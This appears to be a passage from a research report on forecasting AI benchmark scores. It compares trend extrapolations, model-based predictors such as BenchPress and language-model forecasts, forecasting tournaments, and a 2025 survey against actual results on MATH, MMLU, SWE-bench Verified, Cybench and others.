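The figures again include revealed scores as errors of zero, which makes a large difference here. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in the table. With ten revealed, ten of the errors are automatically zero, so the median can be no higher than the smallest of the eleven real errors. The model's reported error fell from 5.7 points with five scores revealed to 0.5 with ten, and most of that improvement probably comes from counting revealed scores as zero errors.

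Models with many scores provide a fairer test, because ten zeros affect the median less among 60 or more results. With ten scores revealed, the median error was 5.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79 scores, and 4.2 points for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 67 and 65. It is more realistic to expect an error of 4 to 6 points than one of 2.57.

The test shows that someone who has a few results for a new model can infer many of the others. Like the registered test of the observational scaling law, it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted how strong the model would be. With no scores revealed, the formula has no average for the model, so it can do no better than predict the benchmark's average among older models, which is a poor forecast of a record. BenchPress could have helped with the SWE-bench Verified question only after the release of the model that held the record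 in December, and only if the developer had published scores on other benchmarks but not on that one.

Relations between benchmarks go out of date. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted their models by release date and predicted the newest third from either the oldest third or the middle third, revealing three scores for each new model. The middle third gave clearly better predictions. A forecaster predicting scores a year ahead has to rely on models that will be a year old by then, even if the forecast of general ability is right.

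The test on new models also leaves out every score that BenchPress had no basis for predicting from the older data. If a developer introduced a benchmark with its new model, and no earlier model had a score on it, the result doesn't count towards the error.

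## Forecasting scores on a newly released benchmark

A newly released benchmark has no history of scores to extrapolate. Usually its creators have tested only a handful of models, and if the test is hard, most of those models score close to zero. To predict how a much stronger model will do, a forecaster has to estimate from those few results how difficult the test is and how steeply scores rise with general ability.

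### Two unknowns and three low scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a model's score as y = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's ability and the two unknowns are the test's difficulty D and the curve's steepness α. Suppose a new test has 100 questions, and models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 score 2%, 5% and 12%. The logits of these scores are −3.89, −2.94 and −1.99, which lie almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line to an ability of 3 gives a score of about 48%.

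Now suppose the weakest model had answered one question fewer correctly.

| | First score 2% | First score 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness α | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| Ability needed to score 50% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Forecast at ability 3 | 48% | 67% |

The forecast for the strong model rises by 19 points because the weak model's lower score makes the line steeper, and the forecast extends that line two units past the last model. If the example used the Rosetta Stone scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, the weak model's lost question would make the forecast date for a 50% score more than a year earlier.

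A model can easily get one fewer question right by chance. A model that solves 2% of such questions on average has a 27% chance of getting exactly two right out of 100, a 27% chance of getting exactly one, and a 13% chance of getting none, in which case its score has no finite logit. Running the model several times averages out the randomness in its answers, but not the luck of which questions the creators chose.

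Some new benchmarks instead start with scores near the maximum. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a test of 544 prompts that people find easy. The five best models solve 96% to 98% of them in a single attempt, which leaves little improvement to forecast. On a stricter measure, which requires consistent success over repeated attempts and closely related prompts, the same models average 85.8%. A forecaster therefore needs to know first which measure will be used.

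### Borrowing the slope from other benchmarks

One remedy is to estimate only the difficulty from the new scores and take the steepness from older benchmarks. If α is about 1 on similar tests, the forecaster keeps that slope and moves the line up or down to best fit the three scores. The forecast at ability 3 is then 51% if the weakest model scored 2%, and 46% if it scored 1%. A single question now changes the forecast much less, and a lower score lowers the forecast, as it should.

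However, the forecast depends heavily on the borrowed slope. With the original three scores, a slope of 0.7 gives 30% and a slope of 1.3 gives 72%. Forecasters can compromise by averaging the borrowed and fitted slopes, giving the fitted slope more weight as more models take the test.

BenchPress solves only part of this problem. It takes the pattern of strengths and weaknesses from other benchmarks but still needs scores from the new benchmark to set that benchmark's average and spread. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's main tests also left out benchmarks with fewer than eight tested models, so they don't cover a benchmark in its first weeks.

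With so few models, it is also hard to tell which older benchmarks are similar. If only three models have taken the new test, an unrelated benchmark with normally distributed scores would have a correlation of at least 0.85 with it about 18% of the time. In a table of 133 benchmarks, more than 20 could look like close matches by chance. The forecaster therefore has to choose similar tests partly by the tasks they contain.

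Even a well-chosen comparison model can be a poor guide to another model's score if the new benchmark tests an unusual skill. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two benchmarks. On FrontierSWE v2, which tests programming, their scores are close, at 69.9% and 65.5%. On RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, they score 64.9% and 29.8%. Fable 5.1, the previous version of Anthropic's model, scored 27.6% on RoboDojo, so it would also have been a poor guide to Fable 5.2's score.

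### Predicting from a written description

Before any model has been run on a benchmark, a forecaster can still predict scores from a description of the test. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) examined how well language models do this in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*. They collected 2,290 published results for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each result, a language model described the task, data source, scoring and prompting method, leaving out the benchmark's name and all results. A second model used this description to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

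| Predictor | Mean absolute error, 2023–2024 results (points) | Mean absolute error, 2025 results (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores in the set | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of tests with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5 clearly learned something from the descriptions. The average is a crude rule to beat, though, since it predicts the same score for a yes-or-no task and an open-ended puzzle. (It is also slightly too accurate, because a real forecaster wouldn't know the average in advance.)

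The main concern is that GPT-5 may have seen some of these results in training. Removing the names reduces this risk. Park and colleagues checked 60 descriptions by hand and found that 59 were properly anonymous and none revealed the score. The 2025 results come from papers published after GPT-5's training cutoff, and the error on them was about the same as on the older ones. Many of those papers used existing datasets, which GPT-5 could have known, but the error was still only 15.1 points on the 549 results from papers that introduced their own dataset.

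Web access was a bigger problem because GPT-5's built-in search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so Park and colleagues built a search tool that excluded those papers. This tool reduced GPT-5's error only from 14.7 to 14.0 points, and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with it than without it.

In the strictest test, GPT-5 predicted 79 results from 52 newly released papers before outside search engines had indexed the papers. This is close to a registered forecast, although the results already existed. GPT-5's error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 with search, compared with 25.5 for the average. On the 23 predictions in which GPT-5 with search was more than 50% confident, its error was 9.3 points.

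The descriptions may still leak information about the scores. Park and colleagues gave the description-writing model the actual score to help it find the right entry in a paper, so it may have emphasized features that explained a high or low result, even without mentioning the number. The descriptions also come from finished papers, written by researchers who already knew how hard their test was. In one example, GPT-5 predicted that GPT-4o would score 68% on word puzzles that radio listeners solve live on air and 14% on the show's week-long challenges. The actual scores were 65% and 6%, but the description GPT-5 was given included the fact that the live puzzles are easier than the weekly ones.

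An average error of 15 points is also too large to be useful on a test where every model scores close to zero. In the example with scores of 2%, 5% and 12%, someone who guessed 5% for every model would be off by at most 7 points. Park and colleagues predicted only the scores of two older models, so their study doesn't show whether a description can help forecast a future record.

Descriptions are more useful for comparing versions of a benchmark. GPT-5 ranked subsets of the same benchmark by difficulty much better than chance, beating Qwen3-32B by nearly 20 percentage points. A benchmark's creators could use such predictions to decide which version to build first.

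### What a benchmark's name adds

Once a few models have been evaluated on the benchmark, a language model can use their scores as well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the results of five similar models on the target benchmark and asked it to predict another model's score. One version of the prompt included the real names of the models and the benchmark, and the other hid them.

| Predictor | Names shown | Median error (points) |
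|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 4.70 |
| BenchPress | No | 4.63 |

GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as BenchPress without model and benchmark names, and its error fell by about a quarter when the names were included. It may have used information about what the benchmark tests and what each model is good at, which would also help with a new benchmark. It may also have reproduced some of the hidden scores from its training data, since all of them came from public sources. The experiment can't separate these two effects. A new benchmark has no published scores to reproduce, so the names would probably help less.

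These errors are much smaller than those in Park and colleagues' study, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because GPT-5.5 had five relevant scores to work from and its error is a median rather than a mean.

### How fast earlier hard tests rose

Forecasters can also use past scores on other hard tests in place of a benchmark's own history. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games which, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, are designed to measure how efficiently AI systems learn new skills. The table shows how far the best scores rose on these two tests and on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

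| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Months | Gain in logits per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 | 0.47 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 13.4% (early 2025) | 61.4% (September 2026) | about 19 | 0.12 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 | 0.97 |

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported the FrontierMath scores in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the later ARC-AGI-3 score, which is for the organisation's standard harness. Another harness gave a much higher score.

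All three tests looked very hard at first, and a no-change forecast would have missed by 48 to 93 points. But the table is less helpful for forecasting scores on the next test, because the fastest rise was about eight times as fast as the slowest. If the best model scores 5% on a new benchmark, the record a year later would be about 19% at the pace of Humanity's Last Exam, 94% at the pace of FrontierMath Tier 4 and almost 100% at the pace of ARC-AGI-3.

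Two of the three rises are also not independent, because the same strong model, GPT-6 Astra, set the later score on both FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. The two FrontierMath scores also come from different sets of problems. The early score is from the original 50, on which 5% is two or three problems, and the later one is from a corrected set of 43. Part of the rise may therefore come from repairing or removing faulty problems.

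Some of an early rise in scores on a new benchmark can come from how its creators choose questions. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models of the time answered correctly, which lowered those models' scores. A different model of the same general ability would have scored somewhat higher, because it wouldn't have failed exactly the same questions. The first scores on such a test therefore overstate how hard it is for the next model.

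A bigger problem is selection bias. Benchmarks become famous partly because developers work hard on them, so a table of famous benchmarks will overstate how fast scores rise on a typical new one. To avoid this, forecasters can list every benchmark released in a given period, before looking at later results, and follow all of them, including those that nobody kept running.

Developers' announcements make this harder. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists nine evaluations in OpenAI's launch graphs from November 2026 and calls the graphs "somewhat selected". None of the three tests in the table is among the nine. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original Humanity's Last Exam as a legacy evaluation and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its index. The original exam, the slowest of the three cases, may therefore stop being reported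 before anyone solves it.

Selection bias matters less if the forecast is about a famous benchmark. Forecasting questions also tend to be about benchmarks that attract attention, so the record of famous benchmarks may be a reasonable guide to them. But forecasters have to judge whether a new benchmark will become famous from what is known at release, such as a prize or a well-known creator.

### What human judgment can add

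Someone who understands a test can better guess how steeply scores will rise as models improve. Suppose each task takes ten steps, and a model fails the task if it gets any step wrong. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each one right 75% of the time completes about 6% of the tasks. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 97% it completes 74%. On single-step tasks, the same models would score 75%, 90% and 97%. In logits, the ten-step scores rise about 1.6 times as fast as the single-step scores. A person who has read the tasks could therefore choose a steeper slope before any strong model has taken the test.

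Language models often mispredict scores on newly released benchmarks. Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors on tests scored by accuracy. They judged that in 32 of them the predictor had underestimated how mistakes build up over several steps, and that in another 34 its forecast was too close to the score expected from random guessing.

There is little evidence that people do better. Park and colleagues asked seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning to predict 20 scores each from the same descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the average, and GPT-5 did better than they did. The students had only two or three minutes for each prediction and couldn't look anything up, so the result is weak evidence about how experts would do if they studied a test carefully, but it gives no reason to assume that reading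 a description is enough to predict a score.

People may have more of an advantage in knowing which tests developers are working on. In July 2026, five weeks before GPT-6 Astra's result, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) said the company had been puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

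A reader of that post could have learned that OpenAI cared about the test and that poor memory of earlier moves explained part of the low scores. Neither fact appears in a list of past scores. The post would have justified a higher forecast, but hardly one of 62.7%. Tripling a score of 2% adds about 1.1 to its logit, while the full rise on ARC-AGI-3 was 5.8. The post's importance is also easier to see in hindsight. Testing whether such signs improve forecasts would require recording them as they appear, and also counting the tests that a developer discussed in public and then failed to improve on.

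## Tournaments that can be compared with simple rules

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts up to several years ahead, and the organisers later scored these forecasts against two simple rules, the no-change baseline and a trend extrapolation. Only a small part of the tournament was about AI benchmarks.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and domain experts between June and October 2022. They answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

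### Results across all subjects

Individual participants failed to beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend. With only 38 questions, a modest difference in either direction could easily go undetected.

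Taking the median helps because individual errors can cancel out. If one person's forecast is 10 points too high and another's is 10 points too low, the midpoint is exactly right. A rule's forecasts don't vary with mood or personal hunches, so there is no such variation to average out. Judgment therefore looks worse when a rule is compared with individuals than when it is compared with a group.

The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

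Questions about unlikely events that didn't happen gave the rules an advantage. Suppose the question is whether a country will use a nuclear weapon, and it doesn't. A rule that gives the event a probability of zero gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a careful person who says 5% gets 0.0025. The rule scores better on every such question until the event happens, when it gets the worst possible score.

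Participants also expected too much change in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. A rule that assumes little change has an advantage on questions like these.

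On AI benchmarks, participants made the opposite mistake and expected too little change. An average over all 38 questions can hide this difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people beat the no-change rule by 1 unit of accuracy on each of four AI questions and lose to it by 0.2 units on each of the other 34. They lose slightly on average despite doing far better than the rule on AI, so the overall result is weak evidence about benchmarks.

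The institute's summary gives neither a formula for the trend nor a separate result for the AI questions. The formula matters a lot for a benchmark like MATH, where the record rose from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022. A straight line through those two scores passes 100% before the end of 2023, so the rule would have needed an upper limit or an S-curve to give a possible score for 2024.

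### The AI outcomes

The institute reports the probability each group gave to the outcomes on four AI measures. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a competition for secondary-school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Measure | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
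| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, although the two groups were about equally accurate over all subjects.

If the benchmark figures are the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one, the experts' misses were not severe. A forecaster whose ranges are neither too high nor too low would average 50% on this measure. The QuALITY result was close to the middle of the experts' range, and a result like the one on MMLU should occur a quarter of the time. The superforecasters' figures are harder to attribute to bad luck, although the four results are not independent.

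A forecast that underestimates a new record usually still beats the no-change baseline, because any forecast between the old record and the new one is closer to the outcome than no-change. If the old record is 50%, the forecast is 60% and the outcome is 80%, the forecast is off by 20 points and no-change by 30. The tournament's low forecasts on MATH and MMLU were therefore probably better than no-change, though not necessarily better than a trend line.

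For MATH, the available figures allow an estimate of how much better the experts did than a no-change forecast. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt reports that the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. The experts gave the outcome a probability of 21.4%, which puts it between those two scores on the same reading of the probabilities. Their median therefore missed by at most 15 points, while a no-change forecast of 50.3% missed by at least 29.7.

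The comparison with a trend is less clear. Extending a straight line through the logits of the two earlier MATH scores gives a forecast of about 98% for June 2024, calculated in hindsight for this report. That forecast is closer to the actual score than the experts' median only if the actual score was above 89%.

The two MATH scores also show how much a forecast can depend on its date. The tournament's initial stage was around July 2022 and its final stage was around October. Between the two, many participants learned that Google's model Minerva had raised the record from about 7% to 50%. In the initial stage, superforecasters had put their 95th percentile for 2024 at only 55%. Steinhardt suggests that some may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better at that stage simply because they already knew about Minerva.

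### MATH and MMLU in 2022

Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts on both benchmarks a year before the tournament. In the late summer of 2021, forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, predicted the record scores for each June from 2022 to 2025. For 30 June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The results were 50.3% and 67.5%, both far out in the tails of their forecasts.

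MATH had only one record score at the time, 6.9%, so it was impossible to fit a trend line. The no-change forecast missed by 43.4 points and Hypermind's missed by 37.6. Judgment did slightly better, but both forecasts were nearly useless.

Even that small advantage existed only because Minerva's score happened to come out on the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right and Hypermind's would have been about 6 points too high.

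MMLU had more data, but barely enough to fit a line. The leaderboard reproduced in Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) lists 43.9% for GPT-3 in July 2020 and 48.9% for UnifiedQA in October 2020. Extending a straight line through these two results gives 90% for June 2022, and a line in logits gives 83%. But the leaderboard also lists 53.9% in July 2020 for a version of GPT-3 with extra training. If that version counts, the record had not changed by the summer of 2021, and the trend forecast is the same as the no-change forecast.

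| Forecast of MMLU for June 2022 | Score | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, without the extra-trained GPT-3 | 90% | 22 |
| Line in logits, without the extra-trained GPT-3 | 83% | 16 |
| No change, from the extra-trained GPT-3 | 53.9% | 13.6 |
| Hypermind | 57.1% | 10.4 |

All the forecasts except Hypermind's were calculated in hindsight. Hypermind's forecasters did best, although they were too pessimistic. The two rules' forecasts differ by 36 points because of one decision about which models to count, so neither was clearly "the trend" in 2021.

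### MATH and MMLU in 2023

The following year's forecasts allow a better comparison, because Steinhardt wrote down trend extrapolations alongside his own forecasts in July 2022. On MATH, he calculated that the record had risen by about 2.9 points a month and would reach 85.1% by June 2023 at the same pace. On MMLU, he estimated a rise of 1.2 points a month, which would lead to 89% if progress didn't slow. He assumed some slowdown in his final forecasts for both benchmarks.

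The table also includes a straight line in logits, calculated in hindsight. For MATH, the line uses the same two scores as before. For MMLU, it is a least-squares fit to four results obtained without extra training, from GPT-3 in 2020 to DeepMind's Chinchilla in March 2022.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | Error (points) | MMLU | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 19.3 | 67.5% | 18.9 |
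| Steinhardt's trend without slowdown | 85.1% | 15.5 | 89% | 2.6 |
| Line in logits (hindsight) | 88% | 18 | 79% | 8 |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 5.5 | 72.5% | 13.9 |
| Metaculus median | 74% | 4.4 | – | – |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 3.4 | 82% | 4.4 |
| Outcome | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

The human forecasts were clearly better on MATH. Both trend lines extended Minerva's jump for another year, and the line in logits was hardly more accurate than predicting no change. Similarly, in the SWE-bench Verified example, adding o3's sudden jump made the fitted forecast worse.

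On MMLU, with four results spread over 20 months, both trend forecasts beat Hypermind's median. They were on either side of Steinhardt's in accuracy. (He thought his forecast close to that of Metaculus, but didn't give the site's median.)

The unslowed trend missed by an average of 9.1 points across the two benchmarks, Hypermind by 9.7 and Steinhardt by 3.9. Whether rules beat people therefore depends on whether Hypermind or Steinhardt is used to represent human judgment. Two benchmarks in a single year are also far too few to show which is generally more accurate.

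Steinhardt's 89% for MMLU also relied partly on judgment. He started from 74.2%, his estimate of what one model could score if it combined the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva, whereas the record was 67.5%. Starting from the record in March 2022 and adding 1.2 points a month gives 85.5%, which is even closer to the outcome. But he also chose the rate of 1.2 points from several possible ones. A least-squares line through the four results rises by about 1.05 points a month and reaches 82%.

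The choice of scale matters less here than on MATH. Correcting for the 25% that a model can score on MMLU by guessing raises the linear forecast in logits from 79% to 81%. All these versions fall between 79% and 89%, whereas the rules differed by 36 points a year earlier. With a few more data points, the mechanical forecast depended much less on who chose the rule.

Forecasts recorded close to the deadline are a poor guide to skill at forecasting a year ahead. The last community median on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, close to the outcome of 86.4%. But GPT-4 had set that record in March 2023, so from then on a forecast of no change was exactly right. On Metaculus' *MATH SOTA in 2023-2025*, the last median was 76.3%, slightly further from the outcome than the July 2022 median of 74%. The outcome fell below the middle half of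 the community's final distribution, which ran from 70.7% to 79.5%.

Another question, Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), closed with a community forecast of 95% and resolved at 94.8%. It opened in December 2021, more than six months before Minerva, so the forecasts from its first weeks would be a much harder test than the closing forecast.

### Steinhardt's ranking of the groups

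After the 2023 results were in, Steinhardt ranked the forecasters as follows:

1. Metaculus and himself, about equal
2. the tournament's AI experts
3. the tournament's superforecasters
4. Hypermind

He ranked Metaculus, Hypermind and himself using actual outcomes. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his own distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. Metaculus forecast slightly more progress than he did, which made it slightly less accurate on MATH and slightly more accurate on MMLU. Hypermind's range for MATH was narrower than his and still contained the result, but its range for MMLU was far off. Hypermind closed its questions about a month after he published his forecasts, so its members had more information.

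The top two places are not independent, because Steinhardt saw the Metaculus median for MATH and moved his own median towards it. He also judged his own forecasts and would have settled any dispute about the MATH result. He acknowledged this problem when he published the forecasts.

The tournament's places in the ranking are based on weaker evidence because its participants had forecast 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. In August 2023, Steinhardt therefore used the Metaculus forecast for 2024 at that time in place of the actual result. He then looked up the Metaculus probability of a score above each group's 95th percentile.

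| Group | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |

If a group's distribution were right, each of these figures would be about 5%. The superforecasters look worse on both benchmarks. Steinhardt defends using Metaculus as the stand-in because it had a year's more data and had done well before. However, this method can't show that a tournament forecast was better than Metaculus's, because it counts any disagreement with Metaculus as an error.

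The 2024 outcomes partly confirm his ranking. In the institute's figures, the experts also rank ahead of the superforecasters on both benchmarks. But the superforecasters had given the MMLU outcome a probability of 7.2%, which suggests it stayed just inside their 95th percentile. Metaculus forecasters had considered it as likely to fall outside as inside.

Hypermind's last place may have had causes other than poor judgment. A participant in both contests commented under Steinhardt's post that Hypermind's traders seemed less informed and that its interface was awkward for entering a wide distribution. The interface also displayed the current score, which could pull uninformed forecasts down towards it. The same person skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did, so even a registered forecast can come from someone who already knows the answer.

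### Metaculus forecasts measured against chance

A larger set of questions comes from a tournament on AI progress that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of research papers on particular topics, and economic indicators such as the value of technology companies. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses Metaculus's combined forecast on each question when the question closed.

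Prieto's baseline was chance, a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole range of possible answers and uses neither the latest score nor the trend. The Metaculus forecasts had an average logarithmic score of 0.70, where 0 equals chance, and about 70% of them beat the baseline. The site's average over all resolved questions with numerical answers was 2.17. He concludes that Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in this tournament, despite the prize money.

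The range of answers a question allows affects how hard it is to beat chance. Suppose a forecaster spreads all probability evenly between 60% and 90%, and the outcome falls there. If the question allows answers from 0 to 100%, the forecast is 100/30 times as concentrated as chance, and its score using natural logarithms is ln(100/30), or 1.20. If the question allows only answers from 50% to 100%, the same forecast scores ln(50/30), or 0.51. Average scores are therefore hard to compare across tournaments, because they partly depend on how the question writers set the ranges.

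Prieto also tested for bias by checking whether outcomes fell evenly across the percentiles of the forecast distributions, as they should for an unbiased forecaster. Over all 69 questions they did, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. It was also slightly too optimistic on economic indicators, though chance could explain that error.

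The pattern resembles the one in the 2022 tournament, where people expected too little from AI benchmarks and too much from climate technology. Prieto points out that some of the other measures in his data are poor proxies for AI progress. One tracks the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another counts papers over six months, and that number can depend on conference deadlines.

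Accuracy didn't depend noticeably on the time between closing and resolution, or on how many people had forecast. Prieto suspects that with 25 to 100 forecasters per question, adding more no longer helped. The analysis has had no thorough outside check, and most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Metaculus's low forecasts of benchmark scores probably still beat a forecast of no change, because any forecast between the old record and the outcome is closer to the outcome. Comparing them with chance doesn't show whether they beat a trend line, because a trend line that missed a score by 10 points could also beat a forecast spread evenly over a 100-point range.

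## A survey and a statistical forecast of the same 2025 scores

Most of the trend lines compared with the tournament forecasts were reconstructed in hindsight. For 2025, however, human and statistical forecasts of the same scores were both published in advance. The AI Digest survey collected forecasts of the best score on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, and Pimpale and colleagues forecast three of those scores with fitted curves.

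The three shared benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. The survey also covered OSWorld, which tests simple work on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. (FrontierMath did not yet have its fourth and hardest tier.)

### Who forecast, and what they knew

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). OpenAI announced o3 during that period, so later respondents had information that earlier ones lacked. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland counts 138 people on the leaderboard who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. Every question was optional, and between 345 and 380 people answered each of the five. The survey's forecast for each question is the median of the respondents'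 individual medians.

The survey form described each benchmark's tasks and gave the best AI score the organisers knew of, and often a human score too. For example, computer science students had completed 72.4% of the OSWorld tasks, and the median engineer had scored 0.66 on RE-Bench after eight hours.

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in February 2025, after the survey had closed. They used the two-step method from their backtest, which predicts Elo rating from release date and then benchmark score from Elo rating. For both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they forecast a lower score for a model with a few plain tools (low elicitation) and a higher score for a model in the best available agent software (high elicitation).

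The low- and high-elicitation forecasts for SWE-bench Verified are 54% and 87%, although the paper's list of contributions gives 55% and 85%. For Cybench they are 55% and 66%. RE-Bench has only a low-elicitation forecast, 0.73. Survey respondents predicted the best score by any system, so their predictions should be compared with the high-elicitation forecasts.

The target dates also differ slightly, with 31 December 2025 for the survey and January 2026 for the statistical forecasts. At the pace the forecasts implied, scores rise by one to three percentage points in a month.

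### Forecasts and outcomes

The table shows the forecasts next to the outcomes Epoch AI reports. The numbers in brackets are absolute errors, and the one beside each starting score is the error of the no-change baseline.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Survey median | Statistical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% after o3 (9.2) | 88% (7.1) | 87% (6.1) | 80.9% |
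| Cybench | 35% (47) | 62% (20) | 66% (16) | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 (0.52) | 1.1 (0.03) | 0.73, low elicitation (0.40) | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% (48.1) | 60% (12.6) | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% after o3 (16.7) | 40% (0.7) | none | 40.7% |

The survey beat the no-change baseline on all five benchmarks, and the statistical forecast beat it on all three that it covered.

The survey and the statistical forecast both overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated the score on Cybench, by nearly the same amounts. The statistical forecast was slightly closer on both. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified was one point, or five of the 500 tasks (three points with the paper's other figure, 85%). Its lead on Cybench was four points, which is fewer than two of the 40 tasks.

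The Cybench outcome is also slightly uncertain. Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.5 on only 39 of the 40 tasks, and the model solved 32, according to Ajeya Cotra. The full score would have been 80% or 82.5%, depending on the missing task, and the order of the forecasts is the same with either score.

### Misleading starting scores

Some of the survey's error may come from the starting scores. Binksmith and colleagues exclude o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because they understood it to be the best of five attempts. They accept only single attempts, since a software engineer can't normally check a solution against the hidden tests. By their count, the record rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024 and reached 70% by May 2025.

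This affects the comparison with the no-change baseline, which was slightly more accurate than the survey median in logits when it started from 71.7%. If it starts from 62% instead, the baseline misses by 18.9 points, or 0.95 in logits, compared with 7.1 points and 0.55 for the survey. So if the organisers' reading of o3's result is right, the survey clearly beat the baseline on both scales.

The starting score for Cybench was too low. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35% because they didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1.

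For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose respondents added a certain gain, measured in logits, to the starting score they believed. The table adds the same gain to the organisers' corrected starting score.

| Benchmark | Score respondents started from | Corrected score | Survey median | Same gain from corrected score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 83% | 80.9% |
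| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |

The error falls to about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified and from 20 to 11 points on Cybench. The SWE-bench Verified correction is probably too generous, because some respondents had started from 55%, and o3's result was a useful sign of what the next models could do even if it didn't count as a record. The Cybench correction is more convincing, because o1's result would have counted and would have given respondents a reason to expect higher scores.

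Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curve to scores of individual models, so the survey's wrong starting score can't explain why their Cybench forecast was also inaccurate.

### Why the RE-Bench comparison is unfair

RE-Bench is the only shared benchmark with a large gap in accuracy between the two methods. The survey missed by 0.03 and the statistical forecast by 0.40. But the statistical forecast assumes low elicitation, while survey respondents predicted the best result anyone could get within a cost limit. The starting score of 0.61 already reflects heavy elicitation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 128 half-hour attempts at each task and METR kept the best one.

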